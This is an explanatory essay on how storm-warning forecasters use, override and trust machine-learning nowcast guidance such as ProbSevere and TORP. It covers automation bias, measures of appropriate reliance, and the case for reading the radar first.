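# How Warning Forecasters Use, Override and Trust Machine-Learning Nowcasts

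## How a storm warning is decided and where learned nowcasts enter

A nowcast is a weather forecast for a few minutes to a few hours ahead. Weather services use nowcasts to warn people of tornadoes, large hail, damaging wind and flash floods. For a long time forecasters did most of this work by watching storms on a radar screen and judging what they would do next. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have trained computer models on archives of radar, satellite and storm data to do part of it, and several weather services now show forecasters the results. A forecast from such a model is called a learned nowcast. It is one kind of guidance, which means any automated product a forecaster may consult before deciding. A person at the warning desk, the post from which someone watches storms in real time, still decides whether to issue a warning.

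Researchers disagree about how much weight a warning forecaster should give to guidance. Some want the forecaster's own reading of the radar to come first. Others want automation to draft a warning for the forecaster to edit. Still others think forecasters should give a particular tool more weight as they learn from experience where it is right.

### One warning, step by step

In the United States, local offices of the National Weather Service issue storm warnings. Their forecasters learn a four-step routine, which the agency's *Warning Methodology* lists as screen, rank, analyse and decide.

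The forecaster starts with a four-panel display that loops the past hour of radar data over the office's area. It shows the strength of the echoes near the ground, the estimated size of hail, the tracks of low-level rotation and the amount of ice aloft. The forecaster then picks the storm that most needs attention. A storm ranks higher if it is strengthening rapidly, has turned away from the path of neighbouring storms, has prompted a report from the ground, has a town in its way, or has a warning with less than ten minutes left. If the top-ranked storm already has an unmistakable signature or a trustworthy report, and no adequate warning covers it, the forecaster skips the analysis and warns at once.

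Otherwise the forecaster examines the storm's structure. For a tornado, the main evidence is rotation. Doppler radar measures how fast rain and hail move towards or away from the dish, so a rotating storm appears as strong inbound speeds right beside strong outbound ones. Rotational velocity is half the sum of the peak inbound and outbound speeds. For example, 96 knots outbound next to 49 knots inbound gives about 73 knots, which is violent rotation. The training treats 30 knots as a rough starting point for a tornado warning on a supercell (a long-lived storm with a rotating updraft) when the surrounding air also favours tornadoes. To judge the air, forecasters use an index that combines instability, moisture and the change of wind with height. Neither number is reliable on its own, because the link between rotational velocity and tornadoes weakens beyond about 70 nautical miles from the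 radar, and the index can wrongly drop to zero if the analysis shows the lowest air as more stable than it is.

No single product serves for every warning, according to the National Weather Service's *How are Severe Thunderstorm and Tornado Warnings Issued?* For hail, the forecaster looks chiefly at how far strong echoes reach above the melting level. For wind, the forecaster checks for air converging inside the storm and fast flow near the ground. A flash flood warning depends on how much rain is falling on the same ground and for how long, which radar estimates only indirectly. After a software upgrade at Flagstaff, Arizona, rainfall estimates were noticeably too high because the lowest beam ran almost along the melting layer and disrupted a correction, according to the NOAA Radar Operations Center's *Release Notes* (2026).

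The forecaster then draws the polygon, the outline on the map that defines who receives the warning. This involves choosing the type of warning and its duration, marking the storm's track, and shaping the polygon to allow for error in the estimated motion. Forecasters cannot enlarge a polygon after issuing it, so they tend to make the first version large, according to a briefing for emergency managers from NCTCOG, the council of governments for north-central Texas. They update the warning with follow-up statements while the storm lasts.

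An experienced forecaster should get through one cycle in about five minutes. The number of storms a forecaster can handle depends on the day and on how the office divides the work. In the National Weather Service's *Severe weather operations*, one office describes splitting its area into sectors, with one to three meteorologists analysing radar and issuing warnings. Still, a forecaster with six threatening storms would need half an hour to get through them all, and by then the first may have changed substantially. A 2025 National Weather Service course lists unexamined storms, warnings that lapse before a new one is issued, and oversized polygons covering several storms as signs that a forecaster is falling behind.

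### Lead time and the two errors

Lead time is the time between a warning and the hazard's arrival. According to the review *The Tornado Warning Process*, US tornado warnings in 1986 gave about five minutes of lead time and covered a quarter of tornadoes, while by 2004 they gave 13 minutes on average and covered about three quarters. Much of the difficulty of the forecaster's job is that waiting for one more radar scan makes the decision less likely to be wrong but shortens the lead time.

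Two ratios describe how often warnings are right:

- Probability of detection = hits / (hits + misses), the share of events that had a warning.
- False alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms), the share of warnings with no event.

An office can improve either one easily by spoiling the other. If it warns on everything it will miss nothing.

A miss leaves people with no notice of something that may kill them. A false alarm sends them to shelter unnecessarily and may make some of them slower to move next time. *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Varga and colleagues, 2026) points out that misses often do more harm than false alarms when events are rare. Let M be the harm from a miss, F the harm from a false alarm and p the probability of the hazard. The expected harm is p × M without a warning and (1 − p) × F with one, so warning is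 the better choice whenever p is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the forecaster should warn at any probability above 10%. This calculation leaves out a good deal, including lead time, but it shows why a forecaster who warns on a storm with a 30% probability has not necessarily disagreed with the guidance.

### The kinds of guidance

The oldest automated aids on the warning desk contain no machine learning. In the 1990s the National Severe Storms Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a Tornado Detection Algorithm and a Mesocyclone Detection Algorithm (a mesocyclone is the rotating core of a storm). Both mark places where Doppler velocities fit a pattern and pass fixed thresholds. *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment* (Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues, 2023) cites studies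 on large datasets in which the tornado algorithm found only about 5–17% of tornadic vortices and the mesocyclone algorithm made many false detections. Both were still part of the operational radar software in 2023.

Rain nowcasts also began with simple rules. SWIRLS, which the Hong Kong Observatory has run since 1999, compares two successive radar images six minutes apart, computes the direction and speed of the echoes, and carries them forward. Lee, Leung and Wong (2026), in *Developments and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence in Rainfall Nowcasting*, rate this as reasonable for an hour or two, but extrapolation only moves existing rain and does not predict how it will grow or decay. The Observatory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used deep learning to predict these changes too, training many-layered neural networks on seven years of local radar images. The output,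 which includes changes in intensity as well as movement, looks to the forecaster like a radar loop that continues into the future. It is most useful for judging whether heavy rain will persist over the same place.

Learned nowcasts can use much more than radar data. In *Pointwise is Pointless*, Miralles, Mile and colleagues (2026) describe a Nordic model they built at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute. One version takes in ten recent radar frames, satellite images, data from private weather stations and a conventional forecast, and produces a rain map for every five minutes of the next two hours. Miralles and colleagues note that networks trained to give one best answer often smooth the rain too much. Probabilistic models, which produce several possible futures, reduce this problem.

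Several of these rain nowcasts are in operational use in late 2026. Hong Kong put its first into service in 2020 and had six running by March 2026. *Enhanced AI-Based Growth and Decay Rate Estimation for Radar Precipitation Nowcasting* (Ko, Kim and Nam, 2026) reports that the Korea Meteorological Administration has added an AI-enhanced radar nowcast to its operations. China Daily reports that a system named Fenglei supports forecasters in China who warn of extreme downpours. The Nordic model is not yet operational. EuroHPC JU's *Operational Improvement of Probabilistic Nowcasting in the Nordics* describes a project to prepare it for operations, with computing time that runs to February 2027.

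American forecasters are more likely to see a number attached to a storm. ProbSevere, from the research institute CIMSS at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tracks every storm over the contiguous United States by satellite and radar and gives the probability that it will produce severe weather in the next hour. CIMSS's *ProbSevere v3* describes the four models in the current version, which cover hail of at least an inch, gusts of at least 50 knots, tornadoes, and any of these. The probabilities update every two minutes, which makes them suitable for screening and ranking storms. Weather Service forecasters have used ProbSevere widely since 2016, according to *ProbSevere version 3*, and the third version became operational in August 2025.

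The Tornado Probability Algorithm, or TORP, applies later, when the forecaster is already examining rotation. It takes the lowest scan of a single radar and marks each spot where the wind changes sharply enough from one side to the other. It then gathers all the radar measurements within 2.5 km and passes them to a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose combined output is a probability. This is closer to a diagnosis of the circulation now on the radar than to a forecast. At a 50% probability cut-off, *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* (2023) reports a probability of detection of 57% and a false alarm ratio of 50%. This is far better than the old rule-based algorithm, but about half of what TORP flags is still wrong. TORP performs much worse in the western United States.

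TORP's status is less clear than ProbSevere's. *AI Tools* (2025), from CIWRO, the University of Oklahoma institute that developed TORP, reports that Weather Service forecasters have had TORP's probabilities in real time and that some have used them in warning decisions. But the February 2026 notes from the NOAA Radar Operations Center do not list TORP among the additions to the official radar software. This is weak evidence that TORP had not yet formally replaced the older algorithm.

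The Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS) forecasts further ahead. Its core is an ensemble, a set of parallel physics-based simulations that start from slightly different conditions, rather than a learned model. WoFS takes in radar and satellite data every 15 minutes and starts 18 forecasts every half hour, reaching three or six hours ahead over a square 900 km on a side. The share of simulations with a strong rotating updraft at some place is informative, but it is not the probability of a tornado there. So Flora and colleagues trained machine-learning models on WoFS output from 108 days and the storm reports that followed, to predict the probability of severe weather within 36 km of each point two to six hours later. Another product, WoFS-PHI, merges WoFS with ProbSevere and TORP and updates every five minutes. The NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory has also trained WoFSCast, a network that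 imitates WoFS at up to ten times the speed, according to the laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026).

WoFS affects what forecasters do before there is a storm to warn about. *Fiscal Year 2025 NOAA Annual Transition Report* (Geddes, Bukvich and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in March 2025 forecasters used it to alert officials in Carter County, Missouri, about two hours before a tornado struck, and that the number of people in a community shelter rose from four to 125. NOAA selected this case as a success story, and the alert was informal advance notice, not a formal warning. The Weather Service has run WoFS as a demonstration since October 2024, on more than 100 days by April 2026, but has not made it fully operational.

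### Trust, reliance and their failures

Psychologists were studying how people work with automation, often in aviation, well before learned nowcasts existed. Their central distinction is between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is an action. Trust is a forecaster's willingness to depend on guidance. *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, treats it as an attitude that matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is whether the forecaster then follows the guidance, adjusts it or sets it aside. A forecaster with nine storms on the screen may follow a tool for lack of time, even with little trust in it. An override is when a forecaster changes or rejects a proposed value or warning from an automated tool.

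Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996 for using automated cues as a shortcut instead of checking carefully. In 1999, they and Mark Burdick tested the idea on students performing a simulated flight task. When a usually reliable aid failed, the students using it did worse than those who had only instruments. Some missed events because the aid did not flag them (errors of omission), and others followed a wrong prompt even though the instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

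Both errors can occur at the warning desk. A forecaster who never opens the velocity data for a rotating storm because no icon appeared on it commits an error of omission. TORP is known to produce false alarms where the velocity data are poor, and a forecaster who warns on such a detection, with the bad data in plain view, commits an error of commission.

Dismissal, the opposite failure, means setting guidance aside when it was right and there was reason to heed it. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described a similar idea, "disuse", as the neglect of automation that would have helped. Sandmæl and colleagues describe a 2019 trial with 35 participants, the overwhelming majority of whom did not use the old mesocyclone algorithm in their daily work. They cited its false alarms, a clumsy display, and official training that encourages forecasters to work from the basic radar data. Given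 the false alarms, ignoring the algorithm looks like good sense rather than dismissal. But the training would discourage forecasters just as much from using a much better algorithm. Appropriate reliance means following guidance when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong, and measuring it is a separate problem.

### What makes guidance opaque

A forecaster can check a rotational velocity in seconds by reading two numbers off the screen, but can't check a learned probability that way. One of the models from Flora and colleagues passes 175 input values through a long series of decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. The effect of any one input depends on the others, so no short rule reproduces the model's output. In a deep network, even the intermediate quantities are learned and may not correspond to anything meteorologists have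 a name for. In *ProbSevere*, Cintineo, Pavolonis and Sieglaff (2022) listed better-calibrated probabilities among the advantages of version 3 of their ProbSevere system and "more of a 'black box'" among its drawbacks.

Some of the opacity lies outside the model's calculations. When a forecaster points at a TORP icon, the display lists the radar measurements behind the probability. But a 60% in Nevada looks the same as a 60% in Oklahoma, and only someone who knows how the algorithm performs in the West would read them differently.

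## How to tell overtrust and dismissal from sound judgement

An override rate means little until one knows which storms the forecasters overrode and what they would have done without the guidance. Suppose forecasters at one office overrode TORP, the tornado algorithm, on a third of the storms it flagged. They could be dismissing the guidance too readily or using sound judgement, since about half of TORP's flags at a 50% cut-off are wrong. *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* puts the share of wrong flags in the Weather Service's Western Region at 85%, so a forecaster there who rejected only a third of them would be accepting many false alarms.

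### The four cases

Guidance can be right or wrong, and the forecaster can follow it or override it. When the model doesn't flag a storm, that also counts as guidance here, because a forecaster may take it as a reason not to warn.

| | Guidance was right | Guidance was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster follows** | Correct following: warns on a flagged storm that produces a tornado, or leaves alone an unflagged storm that does not | Possible overtrust: warns on a flagged storm that produces nothing, or leaves alone an unflagged storm that produces a tornado |
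| **Forecaster overrides** | Possible dismissal: rejects a flag that was right, or warns on an unflagged storm that produces nothing | Correct override: rejects a false alarm, or warns on a tornado the guidance missed |

Two of the cases are only "possible" errors because the outcome is not enough to classify them as automation bias or dismissal. That also depends on the other evidence the forecaster had at the time.

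Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, applied a similar scheme to a simulated military task. They asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 young members of the public to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise the answer. Of all trials in the easier rounds with an algorithm, including those where the advice was right, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% and the cadets in 3.9%. The rates that matter for overtrust count only the trials with wrong advice. After adjustment for people's backgrounds, these were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

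Their figures for rejecting correct advice, about 45% in both groups, are harder to accept. According to the paper, they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals are about what they would get by including every easier round with an algorithm. If they did include those rounds, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms.

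### Measuring reliance

Most experiments on reliance ask for a first judgement, show the advice and then ask for a final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It makes several measures possible. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the first, third and fourth below, and *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes the second:

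- Switch fraction = decisions changed to match the guidance / decisions where the first judgement differed from the guidance.
- Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (guidance − first estimate).
- Rate of correct following = switches to the guidance / all cases where the first judgement was wrong and the guidance right. The research literature calls this relative AI reliance.
- Rate of correct overriding = first judgements kept / all cases where the first judgement was right and the guidance wrong. The literature calls this relative self-reliance.

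Weight of advice suits forecasts given as probabilities. A forecaster who first puts the chance of a tornado at 20%, sees 60% from the guidance and settles on 40% has given the guidance a weight of 0.5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which participants gave a company's AI an average weight of 0.38. Whether this was too much or too little depends on how accurate the AI was compared with the participants, which neither weight of advice nor the switch fraction measures.

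The other two measures, correct following and correct overriding, do account for who was right, but they have to be read together. A forecaster who always follows the guidance scores 100% on the first and zero on the second. Combining them into one score can hide which one changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not measurably improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

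All of these measures require recording the forecaster's judgement before the guidance appears. Two forecasters might both settle on 55% after seeing guidance of 60%, although one started at 20% and the other at 54%. The first has given the guidance a weight of almost 0.9 and the second less than 0.2, but they would look identical in a log of final decisions. Similarly, a forecaster who warns on a flagged storm may have been about to warn anyway, so the warning alone does not show reliance on the guidance.

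A forecaster's first judgement is hard to record before the guidance influences it. A testbed can hide the guidance for a minute, but at a live desk this extra step takes time. Experience with the guidance also changes the first judgement. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports that people who constantly saw an algorithm's risk assessments learned to imitate them, even in predictions they made before seeing the algorithm's. A forecaster who has used ProbSevere for years may do the same, so a high rate of agreement could mean that the forecaster has learned from the guidance, including its mistakes.

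It is also unclear how far the numbers from this research apply to weather. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and most measured one-off decisions. I would use the same measures at the warning desk but would not assume the same rates.

### The same number of overrides, opposite results

This illustrative example uses TORP's published scores at the 50% cut-off and two invented forecasters. Out of 100 tornadoes, TORP flags 57 and misses 43. Half of its flags are wrong, so it also produces 57 false alarms.

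Forecaster A rejects 40 of TORP's 114 flags, removing 30 false alarms and 10 hits. A also warns on 25 storms that TORP did not flag, and 15 of them produce tornadoes. Forecaster B also rejects 40 flags and adds 25 warnings, but removes 20 false alarms and 20 hits, the split expected from rejecting flags at random. Only five of the storms B adds produce tornadoes. The last column of the table shows the critical success index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms.

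| | Overrides | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORP alone | – | 57 | 43 | 57 | 57% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Forecaster A | 65 | 62 | 38 | 37 | 62% | 37% | 0.45 |
| Forecaster B | 65 | 42 | 58 | 57 | 42% | 58% | 0.27 |

Both forecasters made 65 overrides and issued 99 warnings. A improved on TORP and B made it worse.

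The critical success index counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few forecasters would accept. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, TORP alone causes 444 units of harm (43 × 9 + 57), A causes 379 and B causes 579. The order is the same, but A's record shows that a forecaster who is good at spotting false alarms can still reject too many flags. A quarter of the flags A rejected were real tornadoes, well above the 10% chance at which a warning becomes worthwhile under this weighting. Had A added the 25 warnings and rejected nothing, the harm would have fallen to 319.

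Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a formal way to separate how often people follow guidance from whether they follow it in the right cases. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the guidance when it differs from the person's own judgement. They then compare three scores:

- R is the best expected score from choosing between the guidance and one's own judgement in each case, given the information available.
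- Rᵐ is the best expected score for someone who must follow the guidance exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is the real person's score.

R − Rᵐ is the loss from following the guidance too often or too rarely. Rᵐ − B is the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. If the two invented forecasters had initially disagreed with TORP equally often, they would have the same reliance level, and B's shortfall would come from poor discrimination.

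Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would not have addressed the main problem. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even someone who knew exactly when to follow it would have done little better than someone who always did. Forecasters can override guidance skilfully only when they have information that the guidance doesn't reflect.

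Whether a warning counts as an override also depends on the probability cut-off. Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, matched 1,722 tornado warnings from 2018 with TORP detections and suggested 30–40% as a good level at which to warn. A forecaster who warns on a storm that TORP puts at 35% overrides it if the cut-off is 40% but follows it if the cut-off is 30%. Forecasters did not have TORP in 2018, so the matches can show where their warnings differed from its output but not how forecasters rely on it.

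### Rare events

Most storms do not produce tornadoes, and this makes some scores look much better than they are. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley issued 2,803 tornado forecasts for regions of the United States, and 96.6% were correct. As CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* recounts, a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Similarly, by its published counts, TORP was correct on about 93.1% of the radar data points in its test data, and a rule that never predicted a tornado would have done equally well.

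Counting quiet storms also inflates agreement between forecaster and guidance. TORP's test set has about 1,460 data points for every 100 tornadic ones. On that basis, the 65 overrides in the example come to about 4% of all decisions, and both forecasters agree with TORP more than 95% of the time, even though each rejected 35% of its flags. It is also unclear how many quiet storms to count. Holiday and colleagues considered using severe thunderstorm warnings that produced no tornado, but noted that there were so many that tornadoes would be an extremely small share of the total. The critical success index avoids the problem by leaving quiet storms out.

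Rarity also makes one forecaster's record weak evidence of sound judgement. Suppose someone rejects eight flags in a season and is right about six. If half of all flags are wrong, a forecaster who rejected eight at random would do at least that well about one time in seven. For stronger evidence, an office would need to pool records from several seasons or many forecasters, or replay the same storms to everyone in a simulation.

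### Hindsight

If a type of storm produces a tornado 30% of the time, seven out of ten tornado warnings for such storms will be false alarms, though every one may have been the right decision. Reviewers who know that no tornado formed can easily find a weak spot in the radar data that seems, in hindsight, like a reason not to have issued the warning.

The record of outcomes has gaps too. *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* cites an estimate that 45% of tornadoes in one study area went unreported because few people lived there. Some apparent false alarms are therefore tornadoes that nobody saw, and a forecaster who followed TORP on one of them would wrongly appear to have overtrusted it. Timing can also make a sound warning look like overtrust. Of the five worst false alarms among storms that TORP's developers had labelled non-tornadic by hand, two came 3–10 minutes before a tornado, so a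 warning on either would have given people useful lead time.

A fairer test is whether the decision was sensible given what the forecaster could have known. Guo and colleagues' benchmark in principle applies this test, because it scores the best choice based on the information available before the outcome was known. But if every storm in the data is unique, a benchmark fitted to the results can treat each outcome as if it had been predictable. Guo and colleagues address this by also grouping similar cases, which gives a more cautious estimate. For warnings, this would mean measuring how often storms with similar radar signatures, surroundings and reports produced tornadoes.

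Some shifts are also harder than others. WeatherNation's *New Rating System Charts a Path to Improved Tornado Forecasts* describes a method that rates warnings against the difficulty of the weather conditions, applied to thousands of US tornadoes from 2003 to 2017. At night, the probability of detection was lower and false alarms were more common than the conditions would suggest, possibly in part because there were fewer eyewitnesses. Comparing a night forecaster's overrides with a day forecaster's would be unfair without adjusting for such differences.

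### Shared evidence

When a forecaster sees strong rotation and TORP gives a high probability, both rely on the same radar, so they are not two independent signs of a tornado. TORP's most important input by far is the sharpest sideways change in wind speed on the lowest scan, and the next most important also comes from the velocity data that forecasters use.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of rotating storms produce tornadoes, and that the forecaster and the algorithm each pick out 60% of the tornadic storms and 15% of the others. One positive reading raises the probability of a tornado from 10% to about 31%. A second positive reading would raise it to 64% if it were fully independent of the first, but would leave it at 31% if it merely repeated the first. TORP falls between these two cases, since it also uses measurements of the size and shape of particles in the air, which can reveal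 debris.

The danger is greatest when the shared data are bad. Large hail can contaminate velocity readings, and the software that corrects very high wind speeds can fail. *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* notes that less experienced forecasters can find such errors difficult to recognise. If false rotation causes an error in TORP's output, it may also mislead the forecaster, and their agreement will make both assessments look more convincing.

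Shared errors can also distort trust over time. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied how people judge an adviser when nobody tells them who was right. Participants decided which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, then heard a virtual adviser's opinion. One way to judge the adviser is by how often it agrees with you. This works reasonably well if your errors are independent of the adviser's. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on 62% of trials and with a 60%-accurate one on 54%. This method fails when the adviser makes the same mistakes as you, because each shared mistake makes the adviser seem more accurate. A forecaster who rarely learns what happened under a storm at night or in empty country is in much the same position as these participants.

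Forecasters can therefore check TORP better with evidence it does not use, such as spotter reports, the storm's structure higher up and the instability of the surrounding air. A forecaster who overrides TORP because of what a trained spotter sees at the cloud base has a better reason than one who interprets the same velocity image differently.

The rates of correct following and correct overriding also leave out shared errors, because they count only cases where the forecaster and the guidance at first disagreed. If neither predicts a tornado, the case is not counted, so an office could score perfectly on both rates and still miss every such tornado.

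## The case for letting radar interpretation lead

One way to keep a forecaster's judgement separate from the guidance is to have the forecaster read the radar and decide what the storm is doing before looking at the algorithm. The forecaster then uses the algorithm mainly to catch anything overlooked. If the two disagree, the forecaster goes back to the radar data and does not change the decision just because of the algorithm's number. US training already tends to favour this approach, and the argument for it is older than any of the tools described so far.

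### Snellman's warning

By 1977, forecasters in the National Weather Service's Western Region had been receiving Model Output Statistics (MOS) for about five years. MOS is a set of equations that turn the output of a physics-based model into local forecasts, such as the chance of rain. Leonard Snellman, the region's head of scientific services, complained in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that a forecaster could now get through a whole shift by rewording the guidance, without using any knowledge of meteorology. He called this habit "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly.

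Snellman credited automation with a tremendous improvement in forecasts since the late 1950s, and he wanted forecasters to have local computers to run small models and inspect the values behind a MOS forecast. But he opposed an idea, popular with some managers, that forecasters should handle only the first few hours of each forecast and leave the rest to the machine. Storm warnings fall within those first few hours, so even those managers would have left warnings to people. Learned nowcasts extend automation into that period too.

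In December 1975 Snellman's region began scoring its offices every week on how far their rain probabilities improved on MOS, and ranking them against each other. That winter the forecasters issued the best rain probabilities in the region's history, and their lead over MOS, which had been shrinking, widened again. At 16 airports between March and September 1976, MOS correctly forecast 11% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, and the forecasters 28%. For visibility below three miles, MOS got 13% and the forecasters about a third. The two sets of forecasts got about the same result on the Weather Service's standard score, which Snellman took as a fault in the score.

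These results are good evidence that people could improve on the guidance of the 1970s, especially in the bad weather that mattered most to pilots, but weaker evidence for reading the weather before consulting the guidance. The forecasters already had MOS, so the results compare guidance alone with guidance plus a person. The airport forecasts were also for 12 to 24 hours ahead. Finally, the forecasters may have detected more low cloud because they predicted it more often, and detection rates alone can't rule that out.

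### Norman, 3 May 1999

A case from the Weather Service office in Norman, Oklahoma, is closer to the work of the warning desk. On 3 May 1999, 59 tornadoes struck its area in ten hours, and one of them devastated parts of Bridge Creek, Moore and Oklahoma City. Most forecasters had expected large hail, strong wind and perhaps a few tornadoes after dark. In *Storm Prediction Center Forecasting Issues Related to the 3 May 1999 Tornado*, Edwards, Corfidi and colleagues describe the model guidance as inaccurate, inconsistent or ambiguous, with forecast winds aloft that were too weak. These were conventional weather models rather than nowcasts.

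*Warning Decision Making Process During the 3 May 1999 Tornado Outbreak*, by Quoetone, Andra and Bunting, reports that the office's warning forecasters relied mainly on images of echo strength and wind velocity at several heights, which they called up through display sequences prepared in advance. One staff member only gathered and sorted spotter reports. Forecasters used the rule-based tornado and mesocyclone algorithms of the time in what the paper calls "safety net" fashion. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's Warning Decision Support System supplied supporting evidence and sharper velocity images.

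In a 2002 article, Andra, Quoetone and Bunting reexamined the outbreak and identified five things that mattered to the decisions, and detection algorithms were not among them. The five were science-based conceptual models, a focus on radar and ground reports, efficient use of workstations and software, a proactive strategy, and expertise.

As the largest tornado moved into populated areas, the staff expected a flood of telephone calls, but none came. The silence could have meant that the tornado had lifted, a reason to soften the warning. They checked the phones instead of assuming this, and found that callers from around the country had overloaded the network. The forecasters' judgement was sound and relied on evidence that no radar algorithm used, but it was not radar interpretation either.

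The office issued 116 county warnings that night, and the death toll was low for the amount of destruction. But Quoetone and colleagues were describing an operation that one of them was part of, and they also credit live television, amateur radio spotters and the public's response. No other office handled the same storms by starting from the algorithms, so the case shows that radar-led warning can work on an extreme day in a well-staffed office, but not that it works better. The forecasters also had little reason to rely more on the algorithms, because the old tornado algorithm found so few tornadoes.

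Some evidence from the same year supports the opposite view. In a newsletter of the National Severe Storms Laboratory, Johnson (1999) reported that at offices that had used the laboratory's support system for two years or more, lead times rose from 9 to 17 minutes for tornado warnings and from 16 to 22 minutes for severe thunderstorm warnings. It is hard to tell how much the algorithms contributed, because the system also gave forecasters better displays and the offices may have improved for other reasons. Still, this is a measured gain in warning performance, and the Norman account includes none.

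### False detections

Data support the complaint that algorithms flag storms wrongly. The old algorithms were poor, and about half of TORP's flags at a 50% cut-off are false. But forecasters raise false alarms too. About 65% of the 2018 warnings that Holiday and colleagues matched with TORP detections had no recorded tornado. The two figures count different things, so they can't show whether TORP or forecasters are better. Still, an algorithm's error rate is not an argument for radar interpretation unless it is compared with the forecaster's own.

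Holiday and colleagues compared forecasters' actual performance with a rule of warning whenever TORP reached 30%. The rule would have caught about 80% of tornadoes, with about 40% of its warnings verifying, while forecasters caught about 50%, with about 35% verifying. The comparison heavily favours TORP because it was scored only on storms that forecasters had already warned for. Forecasters had by definition caught every tornado in that set, so their 50% must also count tornadoes outside it, which TORP never had to find.

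The same data allow a fairer comparison, between TORP and rotational velocity, which forecasters read off the screen themselves. Among those warned storms, a rotational velocity of 30 knots or more detected about 70% of the tornadoes, again with about 40% of the warnings verifying. TORP therefore detected about ten percentage points more of the tornadoes than one simple radar measurement did. That gain is useful, but an experienced forecaster combines many more clues and might well close the gap.

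### Rare storms and conceptual models

A machine-learning model learns only from the storms in its training data, which include few of the most dangerous kinds. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* that such a model may produce unrealistic output when an extreme event has little or no precedent in that data. They argue that forecasters can recognise such output only if they remain expert at analysing the weather around the storm themselves.

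People at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, still have this worry. In AI Magazine (2026), its AI chief discusses "grey swan" events, extremes that are rare but physically possible, and concludes that "physics still matters". That supports running physics-based models beside the learned ones, but it doesn't by itself favour a person reading radar. In a Met Office presentation, Roberts (2025) comes closer by arguing that expert judgement is needed to get out of "model land". His example is the 1999 flash flood that destroyed towns in Vargas, Venezuela, which a model had estimated would happen once in 17.6 million years. This was an estimate of rarity, not a nowcast, but trusting a model outside the conditions it fits is the same mistake in both cases.

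Forecasters are supposed to have a conceptual model instead, a mental picture of how a type of storm works and what it tends to do next. Quoetone and colleagues give the example of supercells that produce one tornado after another. In the collapse phase of each cycle, when a tornado is most likely, the storm's top falls, its echo loses its structure and its rotation shrinks or disappears. A forecaster who knows the cycle can keep the warning going even though the storm appears to be dying and a probability calculated from the latest scan may well be falling.

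This is a good argument, but Quoetone and colleagues raise the example because forecasters have fallen into the trap many times, downgrading a warning or letting it expire shortly before a damaging tornado hit a town. A conceptual model helps only forecasters who have it and remember it in time. *Proficiency Scaling of Warning Forecasters*, an interview study, found that the less experienced of its first eight forecasters could describe spotting something abnormal but had no conceptual model behind their decisions. Radar-led warning therefore probably suits experts much better than newcomers.

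It is also unclear how well conceptual models carry over to storms unlike any the forecaster has seen. Individual forecasters, too, have seen few violent tornadoes, usually far fewer than a national archive contains. To settle the question, researchers would have to test forecasters and a learned model on the same storms, of a kind missing from the model's training data. The claims in Stuart and colleagues are informed professional opinion, based on a series of webinars and panel discussions organised by 18 meteorologists and a cognitive-systems engineer rather than on such a test.

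### Skills that go unused

Snellman's most lasting argument is that forecasters need practice. He doubted that they would perform well in critical situations if they accepted the guidance the rest of the time, and compared this to "asking an athlete to produce in pressure game situations without ever practicing".

Snellman presented tentative evidence that this was already happening. Forecast accuracy in Chicago had slipped slightly over six years before rising in the last two. The national centre's 30-hour weather charts had stopped improving after 1969 and were worse by 1974. He suggested that forecasters, impressed by the guidance, were contributing less of their own. But he acknowledged that the guidance had hardly improved in those years, and that forecasters may have reached the limit of what they could add.

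His best data are evidence against a loss of skill. Forecasters increased their lead over MOS within a single winter once the Western Region began ranking its offices, and people who had lost an ability would probably have needed longer to regain it. They seem to have kept the skill but stopped making the effort, partly because nobody rewarded it. The distinction matters because feedback can restore effort quickly, whereas a lost skill comes back only with practice.

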